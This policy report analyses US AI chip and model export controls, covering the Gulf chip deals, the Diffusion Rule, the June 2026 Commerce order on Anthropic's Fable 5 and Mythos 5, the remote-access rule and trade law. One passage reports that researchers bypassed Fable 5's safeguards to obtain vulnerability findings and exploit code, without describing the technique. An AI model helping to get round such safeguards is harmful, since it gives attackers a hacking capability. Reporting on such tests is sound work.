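G42 keeps its regulated American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules and checks for its data centres and the people who use them. After the March 2026 meeting, the State Department described it as "already operational". Public accounts only outline how it works.

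A company must be approved before it can acquire the technology. Al Otaiba says that approved organisations follow "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols". Customers who want to use the machines remotely should have to pass the know-your-customer checks that the two governments promised to tighten. The governments have not published the criteria for customers or staff, including whether nationality alone can disqualify someone.

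G42 is piloting what it calls a common operating picture, which would record what its chips do once customers are using them and let American partners see this in real time. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload and every token (a small piece of the text that a model reads or writes) and checks that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework". The State Department said in March that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, so the embassy may be describing what the finished system is meant to do. The embassy doesn't explain how long G42 keeps the records or whether they include the content of users' requests.

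Al Otaiba promised regular inspections, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments", but he did not name the auditors or promise to publish their findings. The Emirati government is not independent of G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American oversight is therefore more important. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities against smuggling.

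If a Chinese weapons laboratory tried to rent G42's chips through a shell company in a third country, the customer check should reveal who owns the shell. If it didn't, the monitoring system might show that a company claiming to be a retailer was running a very large training job, and an auditor could ask why. Outsiders cannot tell whether the system has ever detected such a customer, because neither government has released any results.

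The public accounts describe no penalty for breaking the environment's rules, so the main threat is punishment under ordinary American export law. BIS could take G42 off the approved list or refuse to renew its approval. It can also fine violators up to twice the value of a transaction. Morgan Lewis notes that people may not deal in American goods if they know the goods were exported or transferred illegally, and that awareness of a "high probability" that this happened counts as knowledge. A company that diverted its chips could therefore lose American repairs and support for them. These powers give G42 good reason to comply, but the published terms include no way for it to contest an accusation before an independent body.

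### Microsoft's earlier assurances

G42 had already accepted security conditions from Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with what the two companies called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this was a contract between the companies, which drafted it in close consultation with both governments. The embassy says it set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The companies have not published the full text.

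The contract seems to have a clearer remedy than the agreement between the governments. Microsoft told Reuters in 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than Emirati courts. This gave Washington a private company that could enforce the terms and had technical staff inside the project. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from their joint business, so reporting a serious breach would hurt its investment.

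G42 also gave up its ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, before the United States let it buy chips in large numbers. Morgan Lewis expects that the security measures Emirati companies adopted for earlier licences will shape what American officials ask of others in the region.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, six months after the Emirati agreement. The White House said the memorandum would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence, but announced no quantities or guarantee. The day after the signing, Humain received an allowance of 35,000 chips, the same as G42.

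Humain still needs licences, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while G42 now has an exemption in the regulations. Park calls the Saudi position potentially "ephemeral". She attributes the difference partly to defence ties and partly to compliance. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status that only India shares. American officials also already work with the Emirati authorities on smuggling, and it is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Emirati state funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, so links with China do not clearly distinguish the two countries.

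In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

Qatar's terms are more specific. On 23 November 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" with Qatar ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the exports to Qatar at tens of billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the approval covers 300,000 chips. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, a Qatari state company.

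QAI's share could therefore be almost three times what G42 and Humain each received in 2025. The UAE can ask for new terms under its nuclear agreement when a neighbour gets better ones, but the published AI framework does not let it do so.

### Ceilings, conditions and floors

| Recipient | Ceiling on chips | Main conditions | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None for approved buyers since July 2026; the press reported 500,000 a year in 2025 | Approved buyers and users, security rules, matching investment; G42's approval expires in April 2027 | None published |
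| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in the November 2025 approval | Security and reporting requirements | None published |
| Qatar | 300,000 | Up to 200,000 of the chips for American-owned data centres | None published |

The UAE comes closest to having a floor, because the State Department has committed to "continued" access. Unlike state A's hypothetical promise of 40,000 chips a year, the American promise doesn't specify a number, and it depends on "demonstrable security compliance", which American officials would judge. Washington could also cut off G42 and claim to have kept its word because Microsoft and Oracle would still be importing chips into the UAE, even though access for American companies there is not the same as access for the UAE itself.

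Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia could easily enforce a promise of supply. The published terms do not provide for arbitration, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. BIS also issued the July rule without inviting public comment, and could amend it in the same way. In November 2026, BIS imposed new licence requirements on five other countries with a single interim rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

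The UAE's best protection is its bargaining power. It has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States and hosts American forces. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, as EnterpriseAM notes. The UAE may well keep receiving chips as a result, but it would have to use its influence again at every renewal.

### Is the bargain worth making?

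Supporters of the agreements argue that they give the United States influence it would otherwise lose to China. Banks and ministries that build their services on American chips and software will find it expensive to switch. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in May 2025 that the Gulf partnerships would "lock-in the American tech stack". The Abu Dhabi campus is meant to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November 2025 approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

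Access to American chips has not made the Gulf states break with China, as Huawei's business in Saudi Arabia shows. But no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, so the threat to withhold them is serious. American influence will probably weaken if China's chips catch up.

The most common objection is that the chips could be diverted to China, a fear that led Washington to block large sales to the Gulf before 2025. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the Emirati deal, replied that a server rack weighs about two tons and that an inspector can count the racks. This answers the worry about smuggling well, but it doesn't address Chinese customers who rent the machines over the internet. The agreements therefore depend heavily on customer checks and usage records, which are the parts the public knows least about. Supporters can fairly answer that the United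 States would see even less if the Gulf bought Chinese chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the UAE's new export status against what he called "inaccurate" commentary and says that it will strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The investment is popular in Washington, but it also gives the investor influence there. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal affected the chip approvals and promised to investigate if they won Congress, which they will control from January. They have not shown that it did, and the UAE's help in the war with Iran gave Washington another reason to reward it. But the suspicion is hard to dispel while the terms are secret. Officials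 have good reason to withhold a data centre's security plans, which would help a thief, but that does not explain why they can publish the number of chips for Qatar and have never confirmed or denied the 500,000 reported for the UAE.

Each side also becomes dependent on the other. Nearly all the UAE's advanced computing runs on American chips, often with American software. American companies are putting expensive machines within range of Iranian missiles. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored in just one zone there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks this mutual dependence will make the partnership last, because American cloud companies now need the Gulf's energy and money. He expects the Gulf to gain autonomy over time through open-source models and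 its own investment.

American discretion is harder to defend from the UAE's point of view. A deadline lets the United States check G42's conduct before renewing the approval, and the UAE may prefer a generous temporary exemption to a small permanent quota. But American officials could use the renewal to demand something unrelated to security, such as faster investment or a stake in G42. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before 6 April 2027, even if its data centres aren't ready for them.

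## What happens when a supplier sets AI limits without the other state's consent?

The supplier can impose limits quickly and change them just as quickly, but it cannot count on the other state's help. Since January 2025 the United States has published worldwide chip quotas that it never enforced, drafted a replacement and dropped it within weeks, cut the world off from two AI models for 18 days, and imposed new licences on data centres abroad. None of these measures required another government's agreement. Foreign governments have complained more than they have resisted. Several have stepped up plans to depend less on American models, but there is still little evidence that they are switching.

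### Quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy unlimited advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country had a quota, including NATO members Poland and the Baltic states. Israel and Switzerland had the same limit as Yemen.

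Each country's quota was a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. The Khaleej Times cites an estimate that the quota equalled nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, identifies two purposes: to leave fewer spare chips abroad that could be diverted to China, and to keep countries with quotas at least a generation behind in training the largest models.

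A country in the middle group could get more chips in several ways:

| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quota | About 50,000 through 2027 | Export licences |
| Quota with a government agreement | About 100,000 | Policies that match Washington's |
| Small orders, outside the quota | About 1,700 per buyer | Notice to the US government |
| Authorisation for a local company | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Security rules and review by four US departments |
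| Authorisation for an American cloud company | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing in any one such country | Security rules, and at least half its computing kept in the United States |

Under the US AI Diffusion Rule, a government could double its country's chip quota by signing an agreement to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States, according to a White House fact sheet of January 2025. This was the closest the rule came to a consent-based limit. The offer was public and open to every country with a quota, whereas the Gulf states later negotiated their terms one at a time. A country that signed nothing would have kept its ordinary quota, and its universities and hospitals could still have placed small orders. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security could have lowered any of these limits by amending the rule.

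CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. The UAE stood to gain in one respect, since it already needed licences and the rule offered a clearer way to get them. Some defenders of the quotas argued that few of the affected countries would ever have built frontier AI. CSIS replied that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it would never have succeeded.

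The Trump administration agreed that the rule was a mistake, though mainly because of the burden on American companies. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced it would not enforce them. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The quotas therefore never blocked a shipment, and it is unknown how many governments would have signed an agreement to double their quotas.

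### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration had promised a simpler replacement. On 26 February 2026 a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on a government list of rules under review, and on 13 March the Commerce Department withdrew it without giving a reason.

Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft rule requiring American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reports, based on a document seen by Reuters, that for orders of 200,000 chips or more the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The two accounts are consistent if every buyer needed a permit and only the largest had to offer something in return. A threshold of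 100,000 chips also circulated. It may have set lighter conditions for medium-sized orders, but the department never published the text that would confirm this.

The draft would have made the Emirati exchange of chips for investment a standing offer. Close allies would apparently have needed permits too, so the draft was less generous to them than Biden's rule. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI dominance with national security.

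### Whom the order of 12 June covered

Three months later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests to do this. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

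On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Licences could have made some access lawful, but nobody held one that evening, and Lutnick threatened criminal penalties for any breach.

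Anthropic described the order slightly differently, telling customers that the government had suspended access for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal term "foreign person" excludes US permanent residents but includes organisations incorporated abroad. Under the letter, a French engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, but a bank incorporated in France could not.

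To apply that distinction, Anthropic would have needed to check every user's immigration status, which it had no way to do. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the American law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, so customers abroad lost only the newest ones.

### Was there a good reason for it?

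Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what had raised the risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

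Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 denied a foreign intelligence agency very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the decision followed the government's own risk evaluation, which is not public.

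An official who hears that the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have failed cannot know at once how serious the failure is. That uncertainty makes it reasonable to stop access first and investigate afterwards, but it is a much better justification for the first weekend of a cutoff than for the third. It also doesn't explain why the order applied to allied governments and companies on the same terms as Russian ones.

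Some critics suspected that the government was instead motivated by its dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Administration officials blamed Anthropic for failing to take Amazon's warning seriously. Neither explanation would have reassured foreign customers, because their service depended on a dispute they had no part in.

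The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable 5 users never receive the model's weights. The government could reply that someone might collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

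### The terms on which Commerce lifted it

On 26 June Lutnick allowed an approved list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to access Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

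Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

In its own announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that, in over 99 per cent of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had found, though the filter also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic also said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, warn officials about serious failures of its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research.

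Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. The agreement was between a government and a company under its own jurisdiction. A hospital in Milan that uses Fable 5 now depends on Anthropic keeping commitments whose full terms are not public. If Commerce decides that Anthropic has broken them, neither the hospital nor the Italian government has any right to object.

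### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Évian in France a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, arguing that Europe needed it to protect its power, water and health networks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a compromise under which chosen states or companies would get access as "trusted partners" if they accepted American conditions on use and oversight.

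*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, gives a less hopeful account, in which the leaders did not discuss the order and the meeting was inconclusive. The two accounts could both be true if officials discussed the idea without adopting it, but RUSI's fits better with what followed. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", but the organisations that regained access to Mythos were American, and he alone decided who was on the list.

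According to Al Majalla, the proposal covered what a partner would owe the United States. A partner would also want to know when Washington could remove it from the list and how much warning it would get. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, came close to asking for this after the controls ended, when he argued in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* that trusted partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The European Commission was seeking access to Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme, and sent a delegation to Washington to discuss a regular dialogue on technology. Its spokesperson said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

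By early December 2026, no government had announced a bilateral agreement that guaranteed it access to American frontier models. The Gulf agreements are mainly about chips. Pax Silica, which the European Union and several European governments joined in late June, is multilateral and does not promise access. A confidential agreement remains possible. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, members of Congress asked the administration for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion, so they were evidently unsure what the government had signed.

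### Licences for other countries' data centres

BIS again limited computing power in its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, although it is accepting comments until 19 January. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to computing that a data centre provides to companies from China or another restricted country. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.

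WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could have ordered more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

Foreign data centres must do much of the compliance work. A centre that already provides these companies with computing above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. A chip supplier must ask the data centre who its customers are. If the centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the restriction also applies when someone uses the machines to train or supply models for a restricted company. An operator in Thailand may therefore have to find out whom its customer is working for.

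The rule requires a separate licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received chips and how many they received. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. BIS can add countries to the list.

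The old disagreement within the administration seems to have continued. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote use of chips. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power.

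### Malaysia is asked to enforce a rule it did not negotiate

Malaysia has much to lose. In early 2025 CSIS cited a forecast that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027. The new rule's exemption for recommender systems might cover ByteDance's video ranking but would not cover a chatbot. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

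Malaysia's government first responded by cooperating. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He expected talks with Washington to find common ground. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially explained its requirements.

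But Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry lacked details of the data centres' Chinese customers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), an analyst explains that operators had never had to disclose these details and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators rent out only the building and power, and may not know who uses the machines. Malaysia is preparing a disclosure law, but the digital ministry doesn't expect its data-centre bill to reach parliament until 2027, so it may well come after the February deadline.

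*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. BIS will hold many of those names, because exporters must identify the recipients in licence applications or monthly reports. The two governments could have agreed how to share them before the rule took effect, but Malaysian officials were asking for this basic information twelve days into a ninety-day period.

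A negotiated rule might have come too late, since Chinese companies could have rented machines throughout the talks. Malaysia might also have refused to risk its data-centre boom. But a short agreement on sharing importers' names would not have required Malaysia to accept the whole rule, and it would have served an American interest at least as much as a Malaysian one.

### What the United States gains by acting alone

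The clearest advantage of acting without the other state's consent is speed. Lutnick acted three days after the models' release. Kessler testified that the order skipped the review by other departments that normally precedes a licensing decision (S&P Global, 2026). A treaty partner would have expected consultation, and a few days' warning might have let a hostile agency use the models heavily before losing access.

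The United States also remained free to lift the limits. It dropped the quotas when a new president disliked them and restored the models when officials were satisfied with Anthropic's changes. If Biden had written the 50,000-chip quota into agreements with a hundred countries, the United States would have had to renegotiate with each of them to end it.

Acting once also made the government's later requests more persuasive. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government's voluntary system for reviewing new models. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers after the government asked it to, without a public order.

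The supplier's freedom to change its limits without consent also makes it harder for others to plan. In January 2025 a Malaysian company could read in the Diffusion Rule how many chips its country would be allowed through 2027. Four months later the quota was effectively gone, and by November 2026 the company needed a licence, with no published quota. Data centres take years to build and pay for, so a builder might reasonably have preferred the quota. Frequent changes also weaken any later American promise of a minimum supply, because buyers have good reason to wonder whether the next official will keep it.

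### Are customers switching to other suppliers?

CSIS predicted in early 2025 that countries under quotas would turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It expected China to benefit most because it published the most models of this kind. The Diffusion Rule encouraged the switch by exempting published weights from its controls.

By mid-2026 some of this had happened. RUSI reports that Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to customers in Africa and Latin America. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission proposed new support for European computing and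 open-source tools. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to withdraw a model a "kill switch".

American restrictions did not cause all of this. Open-weight models are cheap to use and easy to adapt, and they were popular before June. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Europe had wanted its own AI industry for years. Most governments also could not change suppliers in eighteen days, and none of these projects shows that a particular customer left Anthropic because of the order. The best evidence of that would be contracts that foreign ministries and banks cancelled or declined to renew after the order, but nobody has published any yet.

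Governments' public statements may exaggerate how far they intend to move away from American suppliers. The European Union joined Pax Silica in the same month that Washington cut Europeans off from Fable 5, and then kept asking for Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells to governments that want more independence, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction, but it fits how governments have behaved.

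Models are easier to replace than chips. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep it even if the developer later withdraws it, and Anthropic found in tests that a Chinese open-weight model could already reproduce the behaviour that worried the US government. RUSI still considers the best closed models better at the hardest hacking tasks, but that advantage may not matter much to a ministry that wants to summarise documents. The ministry still needs hardware to run a model, and American chips remain hard to match.

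This makes cutting off hosted models riskier than limiting chips, even though it is much faster. If customers respond by running downloaded models on their own machines, the supplier can no longer refuse dangerous requests, see signs of misuse or cut off a particular user. The American government would then have less control in the next emergency than it had on 12 June.

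## How can an AI limit be written so that it does not become a ban?

An agreement that promises not to prohibit AI deployments can still let one side reduce access to nothing. Its drafters can prevent this by setting a numerical minimum for access and limiting how long either side may go below it. They cannot rely on trade law to do this, because it often treats quotas and bans the same way.

### When a ban counts as a quota of zero

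The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets each member choose which service industries to open to foreign companies. Once a member has opened an industry without reservations, Article XVI forbids it to set quotas on the number of suppliers or the amount of service. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, where many betting websites were based, complained that American laws against remote gambling broke such a commitment. The United States replied that its laws banned a way of gambling and set no quota.

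In 2005 the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, ruled for Antigua on this point. The judges reasoned that Article XVI is about quantities and that zero is a quantity. They accepted that its drafters had been thinking of quotas above zero, but saw no reason to exempt a complete ban from a rule that a partial limit would break. The panel that first heard the case had called the opposite result absurd, because a law against all foreign services would then be lawful just because it didn't state a number. The United States could still defend its laws as necessary to protect public morals, but it failed to show that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

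The ruling has many critics. One objection, from an American Society of International Law analysis, is that a rule about how companies supply a service, such as face to face rather than online, now counts as a limit on quantity. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, point out that a similar measure on goods would have come under GATT Article III, under which the question is whether a country treats imports worse than its own products. Other trade lawyers warn that governments will open fewer industries if doing so can take away their power to forbid something. This matters for AI because a government that opened its computer services market in the 1990s may have promised to admit systems that nobody foresaw.

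Suppose a host state wants foreign AI systems to run no more than 30 per cent of its hospitals. If it has fully opened the relevant industry, the cap and a complete ban would probably both break Article XVI of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). If it never opened the industry, Article XVI allows both. An agreement that permits a cap but forbids a ban therefore has to create a distinction that GATS does not contain.

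### Export limits and the security exception

Chips are goods, so GATT covers them. Its Article XI forbids "prohibitions or restrictions" on exports as well as imports, whether made through quotas, licences or other measures. State A's ceiling of 100,000 chips a year would break this rule just as an embargo would, unless an exception applied. One exception allows temporary export limits during a critical shortage of something the exporting country needs. Another covers products in short supply, provided that every WTO member can get an equitable share of the international supply. Neither fits a limit that A adopts to keep chips away from a rival's army.

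A would rely instead on Article XXI, which lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supplying a military establishment and an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel considered how much freedom this wording gives, after Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) quotes the panel's conclusion that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'". A panel can check whether an emergency existed, and this one found that it did and ruled for Russia.

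The United States holds that the World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot review matters of national security. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American chip controls, which Washington justified on national security grounds (Jaffe 2026). *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists the case as pending. Taiwan asked to join the talks because its industry earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply, USTR reserved the American position on national security. Even a ruling against Washington might have no effect, because the losing side can stall a case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019.

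B's consent would not make the limit lawful towards other states. GATT Article XIII forbids a country to restrict exports to one member unless it similarly restricts exports to all the others, so a third state could complain about a deal between A and B. The European Community brought a similar complaint about Japan's semiconductor agreement with the United States.

### Digital-trade clauses

Newer trade agreements restrict a host's power over foreign digital services more directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as it took effect in 2020, generally bars members from blocking the electronic transfer of business data, requiring foreign companies to keep their servers in the country, or demanding their source code as a condition of market access. Members must also treat foreign digital products, such as software, no worse than their own. Mexico would break the rule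 on servers if it required American AI companies to run their models on servers in Mexico before they could serve Mexican shops.

These clauses leave a host government considerable freedom to limit foreign AI. They do not cover government purchasing, so a health ministry can refuse foreign AI for its own hospitals. A government may restrict data transfers for a legitimate public purpose if the restriction goes no further than necessary. The agreement's security exception is broader than GATT's because it does not list circumstances for a panel to check. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting such clauses in WTO talks because it wanted to remain free to regulate technology companies.

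None of these rules helps a customer much if the supplier's government cuts off the service. GATS governs how a country treats foreign services in its market, and has no general rule against a government stopping its own companies from selling abroad. A lawyer could argue that the clause on data transfers covers such an order, since a model's answers are data that cross a border, but the supplier's government would invoke security. A state that rents a model therefore has even less protection in trade law than one that buys chips.

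### How a limit turns into a ban

A supplier that has promised not to prohibit exports can still delay them. The 1988 GATT panel on Japanese semiconductors found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were restrictions under Article XI. Japan had changed its procedures in November 1987 to avoid such delays. Delay harms buyers of AI chips more than buyers of most goods, because their rivals will be using a better chip by the time a late shipment arrives.

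The conditions attached to a limit can turn it into a ban. Suppose A promises B 40,000 chips a year but lets B install them only in data centres that A's inspectors have approved. If each centre holds 5,000 chips and A has enough inspectors to approve two centres a year, B can install only 10,000 chips a year, a quarter of what A promised, even though A has not refused any licences. If A then reassigns the inspectors, no more centres can be approved and B cannot install any more chips.

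Some existing conditions depend on the supplier in this way. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an export must not divert chip-factory capacity from American customers, the recipient must have adequate security, and an independent party must test the chip in the United States. The recipient can improve its own security, but it cannot control American demand or the queue at an American laboratory. When an importing country divides a quota among its suppliers, Article XIII of GATT forbids any condition or formality that would keep a supplier from using its full share. An AI agreement could protect the floor with the same rule.

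Suspensions can also add up to a ban, even if the agreement limits the length of each one. If each may last 90 days but A can start another after a single day, trade could be open for only about four days a year. A limit on the total number of days suspended prevents this.

### What to count

The parties also have to decide what their ceiling and floor will measure.

| Unit | What it limits well | What it misses |
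|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical deliveries | Improvements from one chip to the next |
| TPP | Arithmetic capacity across different chips | Memory, connections between chips and better software |
| Electrical power | The size of a data centre | More efficient chips |
| Rented computing time | A customer's total work over a period | Short bursts on a very large cluster |
| Model capability | The danger or advantage that worries the supplier | Skills that tests do not reveal, and tools that users add later |
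| Number or type of users | Who benefits | How much each user does, and who gets access through them |
| Forbidden uses | The harm itself | A system's quiet switch from one purpose to another |

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). The 12 million TPP in the November 2026 remote-access rule therefore equals about 758 H100s, and the 790 million in the Diffusion Rule's country quotas equals about 49,900. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same limits would allow about 330 and 21,900 B200s, respectively. If A limited B to 100,000 chips a year of any type, B could raise its yearly purchases from 1.6 billion to 3.6 billion TPP by ordering B200s instead of H100s.

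Power use is harder to hide than chips because a large data centre needs its own grid connection, but a power cap allows more computing capacity to a state with more efficient chips. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling and a B200 needs 2, a 100-megawatt data centre can run about 71,000 H100s or 50,000 B200s. The B200s would provide 1.8 billion TPP, compared with 1.1 billion for the H100s.

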